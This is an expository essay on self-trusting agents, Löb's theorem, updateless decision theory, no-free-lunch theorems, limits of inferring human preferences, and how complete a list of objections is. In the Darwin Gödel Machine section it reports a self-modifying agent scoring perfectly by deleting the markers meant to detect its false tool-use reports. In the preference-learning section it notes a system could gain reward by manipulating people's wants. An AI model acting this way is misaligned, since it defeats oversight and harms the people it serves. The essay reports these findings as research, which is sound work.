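Löb's proof needs four things: a self-referential sentence, the ability to combine proofs, the rule that T can prove the provability of its theorems, and the principle in step 3 that if T proves something, it proves that it does. For beliefs, this last principle is called positive introspection, meaning that an agent who believes something also believes that it does. Ahrenbach (2024), in *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents*, observes that the most popular logics of knowledge and belief meet all four conditions if their agents can reason about self-referential sentences. These logics also assume that knowledge is true or that beliefs are consistent, and combining either assumption with the four conditions leads to contradiction.

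Ahrenbach's own logics leave out positive introspection, so an agent does not always know that it knows something, though whatever it knows is still true. In one version, the agent may believe a claim only if its other beliefs do not rule out that it knows the claim. An agent that acts on proofs cannot drop positive introspection, because any system with enough arithmetic can check its own proofs.

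The escape also fails for knowledge, because the sentence "The agent does not know this sentence" still leads to a contradiction. If the agent knew it, it would be true, and the agent would not know it. So the agent does not know it. But that is the sentence itself, so the logic has now proved it. Ahrenbach keeps the rule that agents know whatever the logic proves, so the agent does know it. This is a version of the knower paradox. It is shorter than the proof of a contradiction that the escape blocks, and it does not use positive introspection. Ahrenbach argues that any logic for human-like agents must allow self-referential sentences, so his logics need some further restriction.

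### Probabilities in place of proof

An agent might not need certainty about its successor. In 2013 Paul Christiano and colleagues described a system that assigns probabilities to sentences, including sentences about its own probabilities. If the system's probability for a claim lies strictly between two numbers, the system is certain of this, but it need not be certain of the exact value.

The sentence "The system gives this sentence a probability below ½" shows why this helps. If its probability were below ½, the system would be certain of that and so give the sentence probability 1. If its probability were above ½, the system would be certain of that and so give the sentence probability 0. The only consistent value is exactly ½. The system then remains unsure whether its probability is below ½, and this small uncertainty avoids the contradiction.

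Stuart Armstrong pointed out in the same year that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning. But *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) notes that he did not show that a probabilistic agent would trust its successors. It also notes that nobody could feasibly run Christiano and colleagues' system on a computer.

In 2016, Scott Garrabrant and colleagues introduced logical induction, a method that a computer can in principle use to assign probabilities to claims. Ordinary Dutch book arguments assume a bookmaker who knows every logical consequence of the agent's beliefs, which is unfair to an agent that has not had time to work them out. Logical induction requires only that no efficient betting strategy can win unlimited money from the agent at limited risk. Such an agent comes to trust its later judgement. Roughly, if it learns that it will later give a claim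 a probability above *p*, it gives the claim a probability of about *p* or more now. This trust covers the agent's beliefs, but a parent also has to trust its successor's decisions.

### The updateless agent

Demski and colleagues studied agents that maximise expected utility instead of looking for proofs, and asked when such an agent would prefer to change how it will choose later.

Many agents would prefer to change themselves for reasons unrelated to Löb's theorem. Suppose a perfect predictor tosses a fair coin. On heads, it asks the agent for $10. On tails, it pays the agent $100 if the agent would have handed over the $10 on heads. Before the toss, being willing to pay has an expected value of ½ × $100 − ½ × $10 = $45. Once the coin has landed heads, paying only loses $10, so an agent that takes the result into account refuses. Before the toss, that agent would want to become one that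 pays.

Updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai proposed in 2009, removes this reason to change. An updateless agent makes the choice it would have wanted to commit to before it learned anything about its situation, so it pays. In one version, it chooses a whole policy, with a response for every possible observation. Demski and colleagues proved that such an agent never strictly prefers a policy that includes modifying itself. They assumed fairness, meaning that results depend on what the agent does and not on how it decides. For any policy that includes a self-modification, another produces the same behaviour without it, and by fairness the two are equally good.

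They found this result unsatisfying because an agent that settles everything in one calculation never has to trust a later self. A more realistic version chooses one response at a time, but it can fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose an agent chooses between a red and a green button, loses its memory, is told that this is its second try, and chooses again. It gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times, and nothing otherwise. If it thinks the probability that it presses red on the other occasion is above two-thirds, pressing red has the higher expected payoff. Pressing green both times would still pay more, so such an agent could gain by rewriting itself.

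The main theorem therefore assumes that such coordination problems do not arise. It also assumes that each self-modification forces only one later response. The proof compares a self-modification with leaving the later choice alone:

1. By fairness, the modification is worth the same as an ordinary action that looks identical from outside, if the later response would happen anyway.
2. This is worth no more than the best combination of an ordinary action now and any response later.
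3. The agent expects to do at least as well as that combination if a maximising procedure picks the later response, even though the agent does not know what the procedure will pick.
4. By the coordination assumption, the agent's ordinary rule for choosing later would pick the same response, and the agent knows that it will use this rule.

Forcing the later response therefore gains nothing.

### Whether the difficulty comes back

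Step 3 resembles the claim that the proof-based parent needed but could not establish, that whatever its successor proved safe would be safe. Here the agent needs to expect that whatever its later self picks will be worth as much as the best option. Demski and colleagues call this assumption rather strong, and compare it to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know which move it is. They say it almost violates the Vingean principle.

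By Löb's theorem, a consistent system cannot prove the soundness of all its own proofs, however much computing power it has. But the updateless agent's assumption would hold if the agent could instantly work out every consequence of its beliefs. So the difficulty remains, but as a need for unrealistic computing power, and nobody has shown whether a limited agent can do without it.

An updateless agent also needs a prior, the probabilities it has before it learns anything. A logical inductor's early probabilities can be almost anything because it has done little computation, so an agent that never moved on from them would keep commitments based on nearly arbitrary beliefs. *Coherent Care*, an essay by a researcher looking for a better theorem of this kind, accepts the need for a prior as a real drawback of updateless decision theory. It asks, for example, which mathematical truths the prior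 should include. One commenter on the Alignment Forum post *In defense of open minded UDT* thinks it is probably false that updateless agents would endorse themselves in general.

*Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* (2026) tries to replace the assumption in step 3 with learning. It first shows that if the agent's expectation falls short of the value of the best combination of actions by at most ε, a self-modification can look better than the best ordinary action by at most ε. The agent then faces the same decisions repeatedly and learns the value of each combination. Under the paper's conditions, its average error over all rounds tends to zero.

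Some of those conditions are demanding, such as the requirement that the agent's present action give it no evidence about its later one. Suppose action A is worth 0.9 if the later action is good and 0.2 if it is bad, while action B is worth 0.8 or 0.1. A is better whichever later action the agent takes. But if the agent believes that A always goes with the bad later action and B with the good one, it values A at 0.2 and B at 0.8.

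The paper offers two ways to do without this condition. The first covers only situations in which the action the agent takes is best whatever it does later, and the agent may still miss the best overall plan. In the second, the agent tries every combination infinitely often, though more and more rarely. An agent can't do this if it decides only once or if a mistake might destroy it. Occasional disasters can also happen even when the long-run average error is zero.

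The results also assume that the agent and its modified self use the same system of probabilities. The paper leaves open what happens when a successor has its own system, as a redesigned successor probably would. Like Demski and colleagues' theorem, the results remove one reason for an agent to rewrite itself, but do not yet show when a parent can trust a successor with a different mind.

### Testing in place of proof

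Builders of self-modifying systems can also test each change and keep those that work. The Darwin Gödel Machine, which Jenny Zhang and colleagues presented in 2025, takes part of its name from Jürgen Schmidhuber's earlier design for a "Gödel machine", which would rewrite its own code only after proving the change beneficial. Zhang and colleagues considered such proofs impossible in practice for most changes. Their system is a coding agent that edits its own program but not the language model inside it. It tests each new version on programming tasks and develops further versions from an archive of those that work. Its score on SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, rose from 20% to 50%.

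Löb's theorem is no obstacle to this, because no version has to prove anything about the next. But Zhang and colleagues give up the guarantee that Yudkowsky and Herreshoff wanted. A proof of safety would cover every situation its premises describe, while tests cover only the cases somebody tried. If a new version passes all 300 of 300 independent tests, its true failure rate could still be about 1%, even if future tasks resemble the tests. Small risks also accumulate over generations. If each rewrite has an independent 1% chance of introducing a serious flaw, the chance that a hundred rewrites introduce none is about 37%.

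A system may also improve its score without improving at what the test was meant to measure. Zhang and colleagues asked their system to stop its agents from falsely reporting that they had used software tools. One version got a perfect score by removing the markers the researchers used to detect the false reports.

Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022), in *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, look for a kind of reasoning between proof and testing. They want a program that reads arguments about a claim and gives a best estimate, which later arguments can change. Its basic rule is to treat two things as independent until somebody finds a connection. For instance, a random number up to *N* is prime with a probability of about 1/ln *N*. If we treat the primality of *x* and *x* + 2 as independent, both are prime with a probability of about 1/(ln *N*)². There should then be infinitely many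 such pairs, as mathematicians expect.

Such an estimate comes from reasoning about the structure of a problem rather than from testing samples, and is usually much easier to find than a proof. But the same reasoning gives a probability of 1 that infinitely many pairs *x* and *x* + 1 are both prime, when 2 and 3 are the only such pair, because one of any two consecutive numbers is even. Christiano and colleagues stressed that the estimated probabilities don't include the risk of overlooking a connection like this. They listed six properties that a good estimator should have, and knew of none that had them all.

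## From 1996: the no-free-lunch theorems

The no-free-lunch theorems show that no method of machine learning or search does better than any other when performance is averaged over every possible problem. David Wolpert published the best-known one about learning in 1996, and he and William Macready published one about search in 1997. The theorems don't show that a general-purpose learning machine is impossible or that every problem needs its own specially designed method, as some people have concluded, because the average includes vast numbers of problems that nobody ever meets. A later theorem of the same kind, about inferring what people want from what they do, is much harder to avoid.

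### Four inputs and three boxes

Suppose a program has to learn the correct label, 0 or 1, for each of the two-bit inputs 00, 01, 10 and 11. There are 2⁴ = 16 ways to label all four, and each is a possible target. In the program's training data, 00, 01 and 10 are all labeled 0. Only two of the sixteen targets fit this data; one labels 11 as 0 and the other labels it as 1. Whether the program guesses 0 or 1 for 11, it is right for one target and wrong for the other, so its accuracy averages 50% over the two. The same reasoning works for any other three labels, so every learning rule averages 50% on the unseen input, even one that always predicts the opposite of the pattern.

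*Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) gives a general formula for the number of targets that fit the data. With *n* inputs, *k* labels and *m* inputs already seen, there are *k*ⁿ⁻ᵐ such targets. For any unseen input, equal numbers of them assign each label.

Wolpert (1996), in *The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms*, applied his theorem to cross-validation, a standard way to choose between learning methods. A researcher holds back part of the data and picks the method that does best on it. Averaged over all targets, this performs the same as "anti-cross-validation", which picks the method that does worst.

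The search theorem has a similar proof. Suppose each of three boxes either contains a prize or is empty, so there are eight possible arrangements. A program opens the boxes one at a time, never opens the same box twice, and may use what it has found to choose the next. Under any strategy, each possible sequence of results comes from exactly one arrangement. Every strategy therefore finds its first prize in the first box it opens in four arrangements, in the second box in two, and in the third in one. The remaining arrangement has no prizes.

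### The two premises

The learning theorem covers only errors on unseen inputs. If we count all four inputs in the example, a program that memorises three labels and guesses the fourth averages 3.5 correct answers, or 87.5%, while a program that always answers 0 averages 50%. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, note that most of learning theory includes inputs the program has already seen when measuring error. But Wolpert had a good reason to exclude them, since memorising an answer is not generalising from it. In practice the two measures are often nearly equal.

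The more important premise is the uniform average, which gives every target equal weight. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues, 2023) shows how severe this premise is with an example. If all sequences are equally likely, then even after one million 1s the next digit is as likely to be 0 as 1. A uniform average therefore assumes that nothing anyone has seen is evidence about anything unseen. Under that assumption no method can learn, so all learning methods are equally good.

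We need not assume that our world is like this. Arbital points out that human intelligence works, so if the theorem ruled out machine intelligence in general, it would rule out human brains too. The same article warns against dismissing every theorem of this kind. It counts the second law of thermodynamics as another one, and that law does rule out perpetual motion machines.

A weaker theorem does not need the uniform average. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David prove in a standard textbook that for every learning method there is a task at which it fails and another method succeeds. Like the halting theorem, this rules out a method that works in every case, but it does not rule out success in any particular case. It also means that a method must have an inductive bias, a tendency to favour some patterns over others before seeing any data.

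The textbook proof still assumes that the inputs may be spread evenly over all the possibilities. *Overfitting has a limitation* (2025) observes that the original theorem no longer holds if the inputs are known to have low Rényi entropy, a measure of how widely they are spread. The paper then proves a corresponding theorem for uneven inputs.

### What justifies a different assumption

Wolpert asked what formal reason anyone has for expecting a favourite method to do better than others. He never claimed that all methods do equally well in practice. Even if the real distribution of problems is not uniform, it could differ from uniform in a way that favours some other method. In *The Implications of the No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Meta-induction*, Wolpert (2021) stresses that, loosely speaking, method A beats method B under as many distributions as B beats A. He therefore puts the burden of proof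 on whoever uses a method.

Sterkenburg and Grünwald reply that this only moves the problem up a level, because counting distributions in this way again treats them all as equal. They think the burden is on Wolpert to justify the uniform average, which he has not done. They also argue that the average is not a neutral starting point, citing Gerhard Schurz, the philosopher who also proved one of the narrower versions of Hume's Law. Schurz observed that someone who gives equal weight to all endless sequences of 0s and 1s is certain in advance that both digits are equally common in the long run and that no program can compute the sequence.

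Rejecting the uniform average does not justify any particular replacement, though. The past success of preferring simple patterns does not by itself justify one either, because Ebtekar and colleagues prove that the theorem applies again when each past problem counts as one piece of data and the next problem is the unseen case. They illustrate this with a population of creatures, each born with a fixed response to every number from 0 to 18. A creature survives the day if its response equals the number it meets. After three days with the numbers 4, 8 and 11, every survivor responds correctly to those three. If the original population contained all possible creatures in equal shares, only one survivor in 19 will get a new number right on the fourth day. Natural selection helps with new numbers only if some kinds of creature were more common than others from the start.

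*The frame problem in quantitative practice* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about choosing a formal model. It accepts that the theorems no longer apply under reasonable assumptions, but argues that any procedure for choosing those assumptions depends on further choices. This is Hume's problem of induction, the problem of how to justify expecting the future to resemble the past, which mathematics alone has not solved.

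### Guarantees that hold in any world

Some guarantees need no assumption that the world is friendly to learning, because they compare a method only with its rivals. Sterkenburg and Grünwald point out that many standard methods take two inputs, the data and a model, which is a set of candidate rules chosen by the user. The simplest picks the candidate with the fewest errors on the data. If there are *N* candidates and *n* independent examples from the same source, its expected error rate exceeds that of the best candidate by at most

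√(ln *N* / 2*n*).

With a million candidates and 10,000 examples, that is about 2.6 percentage points. A method that picks the candidate with the most errors gets equally close to the worst candidate. So there is a provable reason to prefer the first method, and a similar reason to prefer cross-validation to anti-cross-validation.

This is compatible with Wolpert's theorem because all the candidates may be bad. Someone still has to justify the choice of model and the assumption that new cases will come from the same source as the old ones. Sterkenburg and Grünwald accept this, and add that their account fits deep learning less neatly because it is hard to separate the method from the model with neural networks.

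Schurz instead offers a guarantee relative to other methods. In *No Free Lunch Theorem, Inductive Skepticism, and the Optimality of Meta-Induction* (2016), he describes Wolpert's theorem as a radicalised version of Hume's scepticism and sets it against his earlier results on "meta-induction". A meta-inductivist tracks how well every available prediction method has done and relies more on the successful ones. Schurz showed that some meta-inductive strategies do nearly as well as the best available method in any possible world.

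A related rule from Ebtekar and colleagues has a guarantee that needs no assumptions about the world. Suppose four forecasters each give probabilities for the next digit of a sequence. We start with a quarter of our weight on each, forecast with the weighted average, and shift weight towards those who gave high probabilities to what happened. Our probability for the whole sequence is then at least a quarter of the best forecaster's. If we measure loss by the logarithm of that probability, we are never more than 2 bits behind the best forecaster, however long the sequence is.

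Meta-induction is compatible with Wolpert's theorem. According to a Santa Fe Institute news item, one method can be slightly better than another in most circumstances if it is far worse in the rest. A meta-inductivist who never falls far behind a rival must therefore lose slightly to that rival in many worlds to balance large gains in a few.

Wolpert accepts that meta-induction is a "free lunch". His theorem compares the expected performance of methods considered separately, whereas meta-induction exploits correlations between their errors. But he objects to a prior he attributes to Schurz, which treats all frequencies of 1s, rather than all sequences, as equally likely. He says thousands of experiments in statistical physics contradict this prior. Schurz (2023) replies in *Meta-induction as a solution to the no free lunch theorem* that meta-induction does not depend on any particular prior.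 Its guarantee is still only relative to the available methods, so if they all fail, the meta-inductivist fails too.

### Simplicity as an escape

Machine learning methods predict well in practice, which a relative guarantee does not explain. Goldblum and colleagues attribute this success to a bias towards simplicity that neural networks share with real-world data. They measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given piece of data. Very few pieces of data have short programs. The chance that a random string has a program at least 21 bits shorter than itself is at most about one in a million. A uniform average over targets is therefore almost entirely an average over data with no pattern to learn.

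Real data, by contrast, can often be compressed. Goldblum and colleagues compressed a collection of Amazon reviews to 393 megabytes, but only to 837 megabytes after shuffling it. This rules out a uniform source for the text, though hardly anyone would have expected one. Their results on labels are more relevant, because the theorem averages over labellings. They used trained networks to compress labels far more than would be possible if the labels were arbitrary, and this worked for two sets of images and most of the tables they tried.

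Next they looked for the same preference in the networks. They arranged data on subjects such as airline delays and advertising clicks as pictures and trained an image-recognition network on them. The network predicted new cases well, although the data had no spatial structure. They also gave the language model GPT-3 number sequences produced by short formulas, such as 0, 3, 8, 15, which comes from (2 + *i*) × *i*. The probability GPT-3 assigned to a sequence fell exponentially as its formula grew more complex.

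GPT-3 could have picked up this preference from its training text, so Goldblum and colleagues also tested GPT-2 models with random, untrained parameters. They generated sequences of 100 binary symbols and measured the length of the shortest block that produces each sequence when repeated. This length averaged 98.36 for purely random sequences, about 98.0 for sequences from untrained models, and between 46 and 61 for those from trained models. The difference between untrained models and random sequences is tiny, but with 100,000 sequences from each source, chance cannot explain it. On this measure, nearly all of the preference for simplicity came from training.

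They also tested whether one learner can handle both small and large datasets. GoogLeNet is a small image classifier, and ViT-B/16 is a larger, more flexible one. The combined model averages their outputs, with a penalty for relying on the larger network:

| Accuracy | CIFAR-10 (small) | CIFAR-100 (small) | ImageNet (large) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GoogLeNet | 93.8% | 75.2% | 69.8% |
| ViT-B/16 | 72.0% | 48.1% | 81.1% |
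| Combined | 93.9% | 72.0% | 81.1% |

The combined model matches the better network on two of the three datasets and scores about three points lower on the third. This is good evidence against the view that a person must choose a special method for each problem. Goldblum and colleagues acknowledge that some of their experiments are only proofs of concept, and that nobody can prove mathematically that all real data are simple.

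### Simple in which language?

Ebtekar and colleagues agree that simplicity matters but ask what makes something simple. Suppose a function on the numbers 0 to 18 returns 4 for 4, 8 for 8 and 11 for 11. The obvious candidate returns every number unchanged, so it gives 0 for 0. Another candidate, *x* + (*x* − 4)(*x* − 8)(*x* − 11), reduced to its remainder after division by 19, fits the same data but gives 9 for 0. We call this one complicated, but it would be simple in a language with a short word for it. In this sense, any preference can count as a preference for simplicity.

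Ebtekar and colleagues propose replacing simplicity with accessibility, meaning how short a description can be for someone with a given stock of information. To reproduce *Hamlet*, one person may need the full text, another a short command that downloads it, and a third only the title. They define an ideal predictor that weighs every possible program by its length, given all the information available. This is a version of Solomonoff induction, which dates from 1964. They prove that a rival can do substantially better only if its code already contains further information about the data to be predicted. The ideal predictor may still predict badly, but no realistic alternative would do much better. It can't be used in practice, because the halting problem prevents any program from computing it.

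Even in an orderly world, learning has limits. *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?* (2026) distinguishes predicting within the range of the data from predicting beyond it. Assumptions such as smoothness connect nearby inputs, so the conditions of Wolpert's theorem don't hold within that range, but these assumptions don't settle what happens far outside it. For example, if a bridge's movements under light loads fit both a straight line and a curve that bends sharply under heavy loads, engineers may not be able to tell which is right by taking more measurements under light loads.

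The argument against general learning machines therefore rules out only a method that learns well in every logically possible world. A single method can still learn a great deal in a world with regularities that suit it. Whether anyone can justify expecting those regularities to continue is still an open philosophical question.

### Inferring what people want

Developers who want an AI system to serve people's preferences might have it infer those preferences from behaviour, an approach known as inverse reinforcement learning. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove a no-free-lunch theorem about this approach. They describe a person by a reward function R, which gives a value to each action in each situation, and a planner *p*, which turns a reward function into behaviour. The planner includes all of the person's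 skills, biases and mistakes. The person's policy π, which lists what the person does in every situation, is *p*(R).

An observer sees only the policy and has to infer the reward function R from it. Suppose a woman chooses tea over coffee every morning. She may like tea and choose well, hate tea and reliably choose what she likes least, or have no preference and pick tea out of habit. The general theorem is that for any policy and any reward function, some planner maps the reward function to the policy. The proof takes one line, because a planner can ignore the reward function and always produce that policy.

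Watching her for longer does not help, because Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows what she would do in every situation. They apply a result by Everitt and colleagues, which implies that whatever an AI system does in this state of ignorance, its loss would be at least half the worst possible loss under some reward function.

### Why simplicity does not help here

The usual reply to a no-free-lunch theorem is to prefer simple hypotheses. Armstrong and Mindermann show that this fails for pairs of planner and reward function. No pair that fits can be much simpler than the policy itself, because applying the planner to the reward function produces the policy. But at least three absurd pairs are almost as simple as the policy:

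- The person wants nothing, and the planner simply produces the policy.
- The person wants to do exactly what the policy prescribes, and always takes the action with the highest immediate reward.
- The person wants to do anything except what the policy prescribes, and always takes the action with the lowest immediate reward.

A program for any of the absurd pairs needs only the policy and a few extra lines. The result assumes a reasonable language, one that can express basic steps such as "take the largest" briefly, because someone could invent a language in which the correct pair has a very short code. Armstrong and Mindermann also considered complexity measures that include running time, and found that absurd pairs could still score well.

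The correct pair is probably more complex. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A full account of someone's planner would have to specify how strong this effect is and why it seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. It would also have to distinguish mistakes from unusual tastes, and people from different cultures do this differently. Armstrong and Mindermann support the claim of greater complexity with such examples, but state it only as a conjecture.

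However, simplicity fails whether or not the conjecture is true. If both parts of the correct pair are reversed, the person wants the opposite of what she really wants and pursues it in the opposite way, which results in the same policy. Describing the reversals takes only a few more symbols, so a preference for simplicity cannot reliably distinguish what a person wants from its exact opposite.

In both theorems, many hypotheses fit the data equally well. In Wolpert's theorem, the rival targets disagree about an unseen input. A learner that prefers simple targets makes a prediction about that input, and in an orderly world the prediction is often right. But Armstrong and Mindermann's rival pairs agree about everything the person would ever do, so no behaviour can show which pair is right. An orderly world makes the behaviour easier to predict, but it doesn't help separate wants from mistakes.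 So although both results are called no-free-lunch theorems, the fact that simplicity gets round the first is not a reason to dismiss the second.

### Assumptions that help

The theorem does not rule out learning what people want. People judge one another's wants and mistakes all the time, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions they did not learn from observation alone. They call these normative assumptions, and see the need for them as an instance of the gap between "is" and "ought".

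One common assumption, called noisy rationality, is that people usually choose what is best for them and make serious mistakes less often than minor ones. This excludes the woman who hates tea and reliably chooses it. Bradley-Terry training of reward models makes a similar assumption about the people who compare answers. But human mistakes are often systematic. If someone repeatedly puts off a task that matters to her, a system that assumes only random mistakes will infer that she doesn't want to do it. Other researchers have therefore built particular biases into their models, such as short-sighted planning or giving too little weight to the future.

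Looking inside the decision process can also help. In Armstrong and Mindermann's example, Alice is playing poker against Bob and calls his bet with a hand that loses only if he has two particular cards. She may want to win his money and think, from the odds, that she will. Or she may want to flatter him by losing and think, from his confident play, that he has those cards. The two motives have exactly opposite reward functions but lead to the same action. If Alice were a program, we could read its code to see whether it calls when it expects to win or when it expects to lose. We would still have to assume that a variable labelled "probability of winning" represents that probability, and finding the corresponding parts of a human brain would be far harder.

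The choice of assumptions matters most when an AI system can influence the people it is learning from. Suppose a manipulative advertisement gets people to buy a product. They may now want the product and be acting rationally, or they may want what they wanted before and the advertisement has overridden their judgement. Everything they do is consistent with either explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann show that a system that assigns even a small probability to the first explanation may increase its expected reward by pushing people towards wants that are easy to satisfy.

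Later work has tried to learn people's biases instead of listing them in advance. One early attempt is the 2019 conference submission *Inferring reward functions from demonstrators with unknown biases*, which Armstrong and Mindermann call promising. Its method starts with a flexible planner that is noisily rational, then adjusts it to fit the behaviour of an agent that makes systematic mistakes. This assumes only that people are close to noisily rational, which is weaker than assuming they are exactly so. Another approach trains the planner on examples, but someone must already know what the people in those examples wanted. Both approaches can reduce how much developers have to assume, but some assumptions will always be needed because the theorem holds however much behaviour a system observes.

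## Judging whether a list of objections is complete

Before we call an argument closed, we need a positive reason to think that nobody has missed an objection. That reason is hard to find, because people cannot simply look for premises they have never thought of. Lakatos studied how such premises are discovered in mathematics, and psychologists have measured how badly people judge what a list leaves out. A few methods can prove a list complete within stated limits, or at least estimate how much is missing.

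### Premises that only a counterexample reveals

Leonhard Euler noticed in 1750 that the corners, edges and faces of a polyhedron, a solid with flat faces, seem to obey the formula V − E + F = 2. For example, a cube has 8 corners, 12 edges and 6 faces. The philosopher Lakatos (1963), in *Proofs and Refutations (I)*, retold the history of this formula as a conversation in an imaginary classroom. The teacher presents a proof that goes back to Augustin-Louis Cauchy in 1811:

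1. Imagine that the solid is hollow and made of thin rubber. Cut out one face and stretch the rest flat. Since one face has gone, we now need to show that V − E + F = 1.
2. Draw diagonals until every face is a triangle. Each diagonal adds one edge and one face, so the total stays the same.
3. Remove the triangles one by one. Each time we lose either one edge and one face, or two edges, one corner and one face, so the total again stays the same. The last triangle gives 3 − 3 + 1 = 1.

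The pupils soon find exceptions. If we take a triangle from the middle of the flat network, we lose a face but no edge, so step 3 is wrong as it stands, although the formula still holds for the cube. A cube with a smaller cube-shaped hole inside it contradicts the formula itself, because 16 − 24 + 12 = 4. Simon Lhuilier described this solid about a year after Cauchy published his proof, having seen crystals enclosed in other crystals in a friend's mineral collection. A picture frame also contradicts the formula, with a total of 0.

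Some mathematicians protected the formula by changing the definition of a polyhedron, a move Lakatos calls monster-barring. As late as 1890, Ernest de Jonquières wrote that Cauchy's proof should have ended all doubt, and he dismissed Lhuilier's solid as two separate polyhedra. Lakatos recommends finding the step in the proof that fails and making that step a condition of the theorem. The hollow cube fails at step 1 because, whichever face we remove, the rest will not stretch flat.

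This remedy works only if the failing step is on the list. One pupil also proposes a cylinder, which has no corners, two circular edges and three faces, so that 0 − 2 + 3 = 1. In a later part of the series, Lakatos has the class check the cylinder against the premises of the proof. It passes the first step, because the rest stretches flat once the bottom is cut out. The stated premise for step 2 is that every diagonal cuts a face in two, and the cylinder satisfies this because it has no corners and therefore no diagonals. The cylinder thus breaks the formula without breaking any stated premise. One pupil protests that everyone had assumed the faces could be divided into triangles. Another replies that before the cylinder appeared, nobody could conceive that this might be false.

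A counterexample shows that a premise is missing, but not which one. As another pupil points out, the condition "all polyhedra have at least 17 edges" would also exclude the cylinder, but it would exclude the cube too. Currie (1979), in *Lakatos's Philosophy of Mathematics*, gives a case from another branch of mathematics. Cauchy had given a flawed proof that when a sequence of continuous functions converges, its limit is continuous too. Niels Abel knew of an exception and restricted the theorem to a much smaller class of functions than necessary. Philipp Seidel later reread the proof and found the unstated condition, now known as uniform convergence.

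Lakatos does not say that this process must end. One pupil in his dialogue thinks the refutations may stop when the class reaches the truth, but adds that "we shall not know when", while another still hopes for certainty. Currie objects that Lakatos offers no rule for when to stop stretching the meaning of a word like "polyhedron", and without one people may never stop finding exceptions.

Mathematicians can rule out further counterexamples by fixing the meaning of "polyhedron" in advance. If they define it as a surface that can be deformed into a sphere, with faces that can each be deformed into a flat disc, Euler's formula is a theorem. This definition excludes the cylinder, because its curved side is a ring. But the theorem no longer covers everything that someone might reasonably call a polyhedron. This is acceptable in geometry, but someone who asks whether a decision procedure can be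 fair cannot choose whatever meaning of "fair" makes the proof work.

### How little people notice what is missing

Engineers use a diagram called a fault tree to list the ways a system can fail. In 1978 Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein published experiments on whether people notice when such a tree lacks major branches. *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) gives the details.

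Students saw a tree of reasons why a car might fail to start. The full version had six named branches, such as the battery and the fuel system, and a seventh for all other problems. Two other groups saw trees missing three of the named branches. The instructions warned everyone that the named branches probably did not cover every possibility. The students then estimated how many of every 100 starting failures belonged to each branch they saw.

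The students with the full tree attributed 39 failures in 100 to the starting system, the ignition system and mischief, and 7.8 to "other". If a group whose tree lacked those three branches had noticed what was missing, it should have put about 46.8 under "other". It put 14. The experimenters also tested professional car mechanics, who had about 15 years of experience on average:

| Group | Branches removed | "Other" after full adjustment | "Other" as estimated |
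|---|---|---|---|
| 29 students | Starting, ignition, mischief | 46.8% | 14.0% |
| 26 students | Battery, fuel, engine | 61.1% | 22.7% |
| 16 mechanics | Starting, ignition, mischief | 44.1% | 21.5% |

People gave most of the missing share to the branches they could see. For instance, the battery's share rose from 26% to 43% among students given the first shortened tree. In a second study, people who saw a shortened tree also thought a car was less likely to fail to start. A short list of objections may likewise make an argument seem stronger as well as more complete.

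The mechanics moved about 41% of the missing share to "other", while students with the same tree moved about 16%, so Slovic and colleagues are a little harsh in describing the mechanics as almost as insensitive to the omissions as the students. The groups of mechanics were small, but a later study, *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment*, also reports that people who knew more about the subject were more accurate and less biased, though they still did not adjust fully.

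Researchers disagree about the cause. Hirt and Castellan argued in 1988 that people redefine the branches they see. For example, someone may remember that a cable can be faulty but file it under "battery" because the tree has no ignition branch. Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, called this explanation ambiguity and tested it against two others. Availability means that causes come to mind less easily when the tree does not show them, and credibility means that people trust whoever drew the tree to have included the main causes.

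Which explanation is right matters because only availability involves a failure of imagination. Trusting a competent author can be sensible, and a mechanic judging the "other" category is also dealing with a familiar kind of machine. Judging whether a new proof has hidden premises is a different task, which these experiments did not measure. They still give a reason to distrust the feeling that a list is complete, even when an expert has it.

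### When a failed search is evidence

The philosopher Kyle Stanford found a similar weakness in scientific theorising. In *Exceeding Our Grasp* (2006), he notes that scientists often support a theory by eliminating its rivals, which works only if they have considered the right theory. One of his examples is Charles Darwin's theory of heredity, in which particles from every part of the parent's body pass to the child. On Stanford's account, Darwin never really grasped the alternative that parent and child are alike because both develop from the same inherited material, even after Francis Galton proposed a version of it. Stanford calls such missed theories "unconceived alternatives" and infers that scientists today are probably missing some too.

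Richard Dawid, Stephan Hartmann and Jan Sprenger are more hopeful in *The No Alternatives Argument* (2015). They argue that it can count in favour of a theory that scientists have looked hard for alternatives and found none. They treat the number of alternatives as unknown, and assume that the more there are, the more likely scientists are to find one and the less likely the existing theory is to be right. They prove that, under these and some further conditions, a failed search raises the probability of the theory. They acknowledge that the increase may be tiny, since the search may also have failed because the problem was too hard for the people working on it.

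The same reasoning applies to escapes from an impossibility argument. Suppose we start with a 50% probability that no escape exists. If a search had a 90% chance of finding any escape that existed, its failure raises that probability to about 91%. If the search had only a 10% chance, the probability rises to about 53%. Stanford's cases and the theorem of Dawid and colleagues are therefore compatible. A failed search is always some evidence that no escape exists, but the history of unconceived alternatives is a reason to think this evidence is often weak.

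If nobody has found another loophole, the strength of that evidence depends on who was looking and whether they would have recognised one. For ninety years logicians have had good reason to look for a function that people can calculate by rule and a Turing machine cannot, and a clear example would be easy to recognise. Most physicists, by contrast, stopped looking for loopholes in Coleman and Mandula's theorem once they believed it. When people stop looking because they accept an impossibility argument, their failure to find a loophole is not evidence for the argument.

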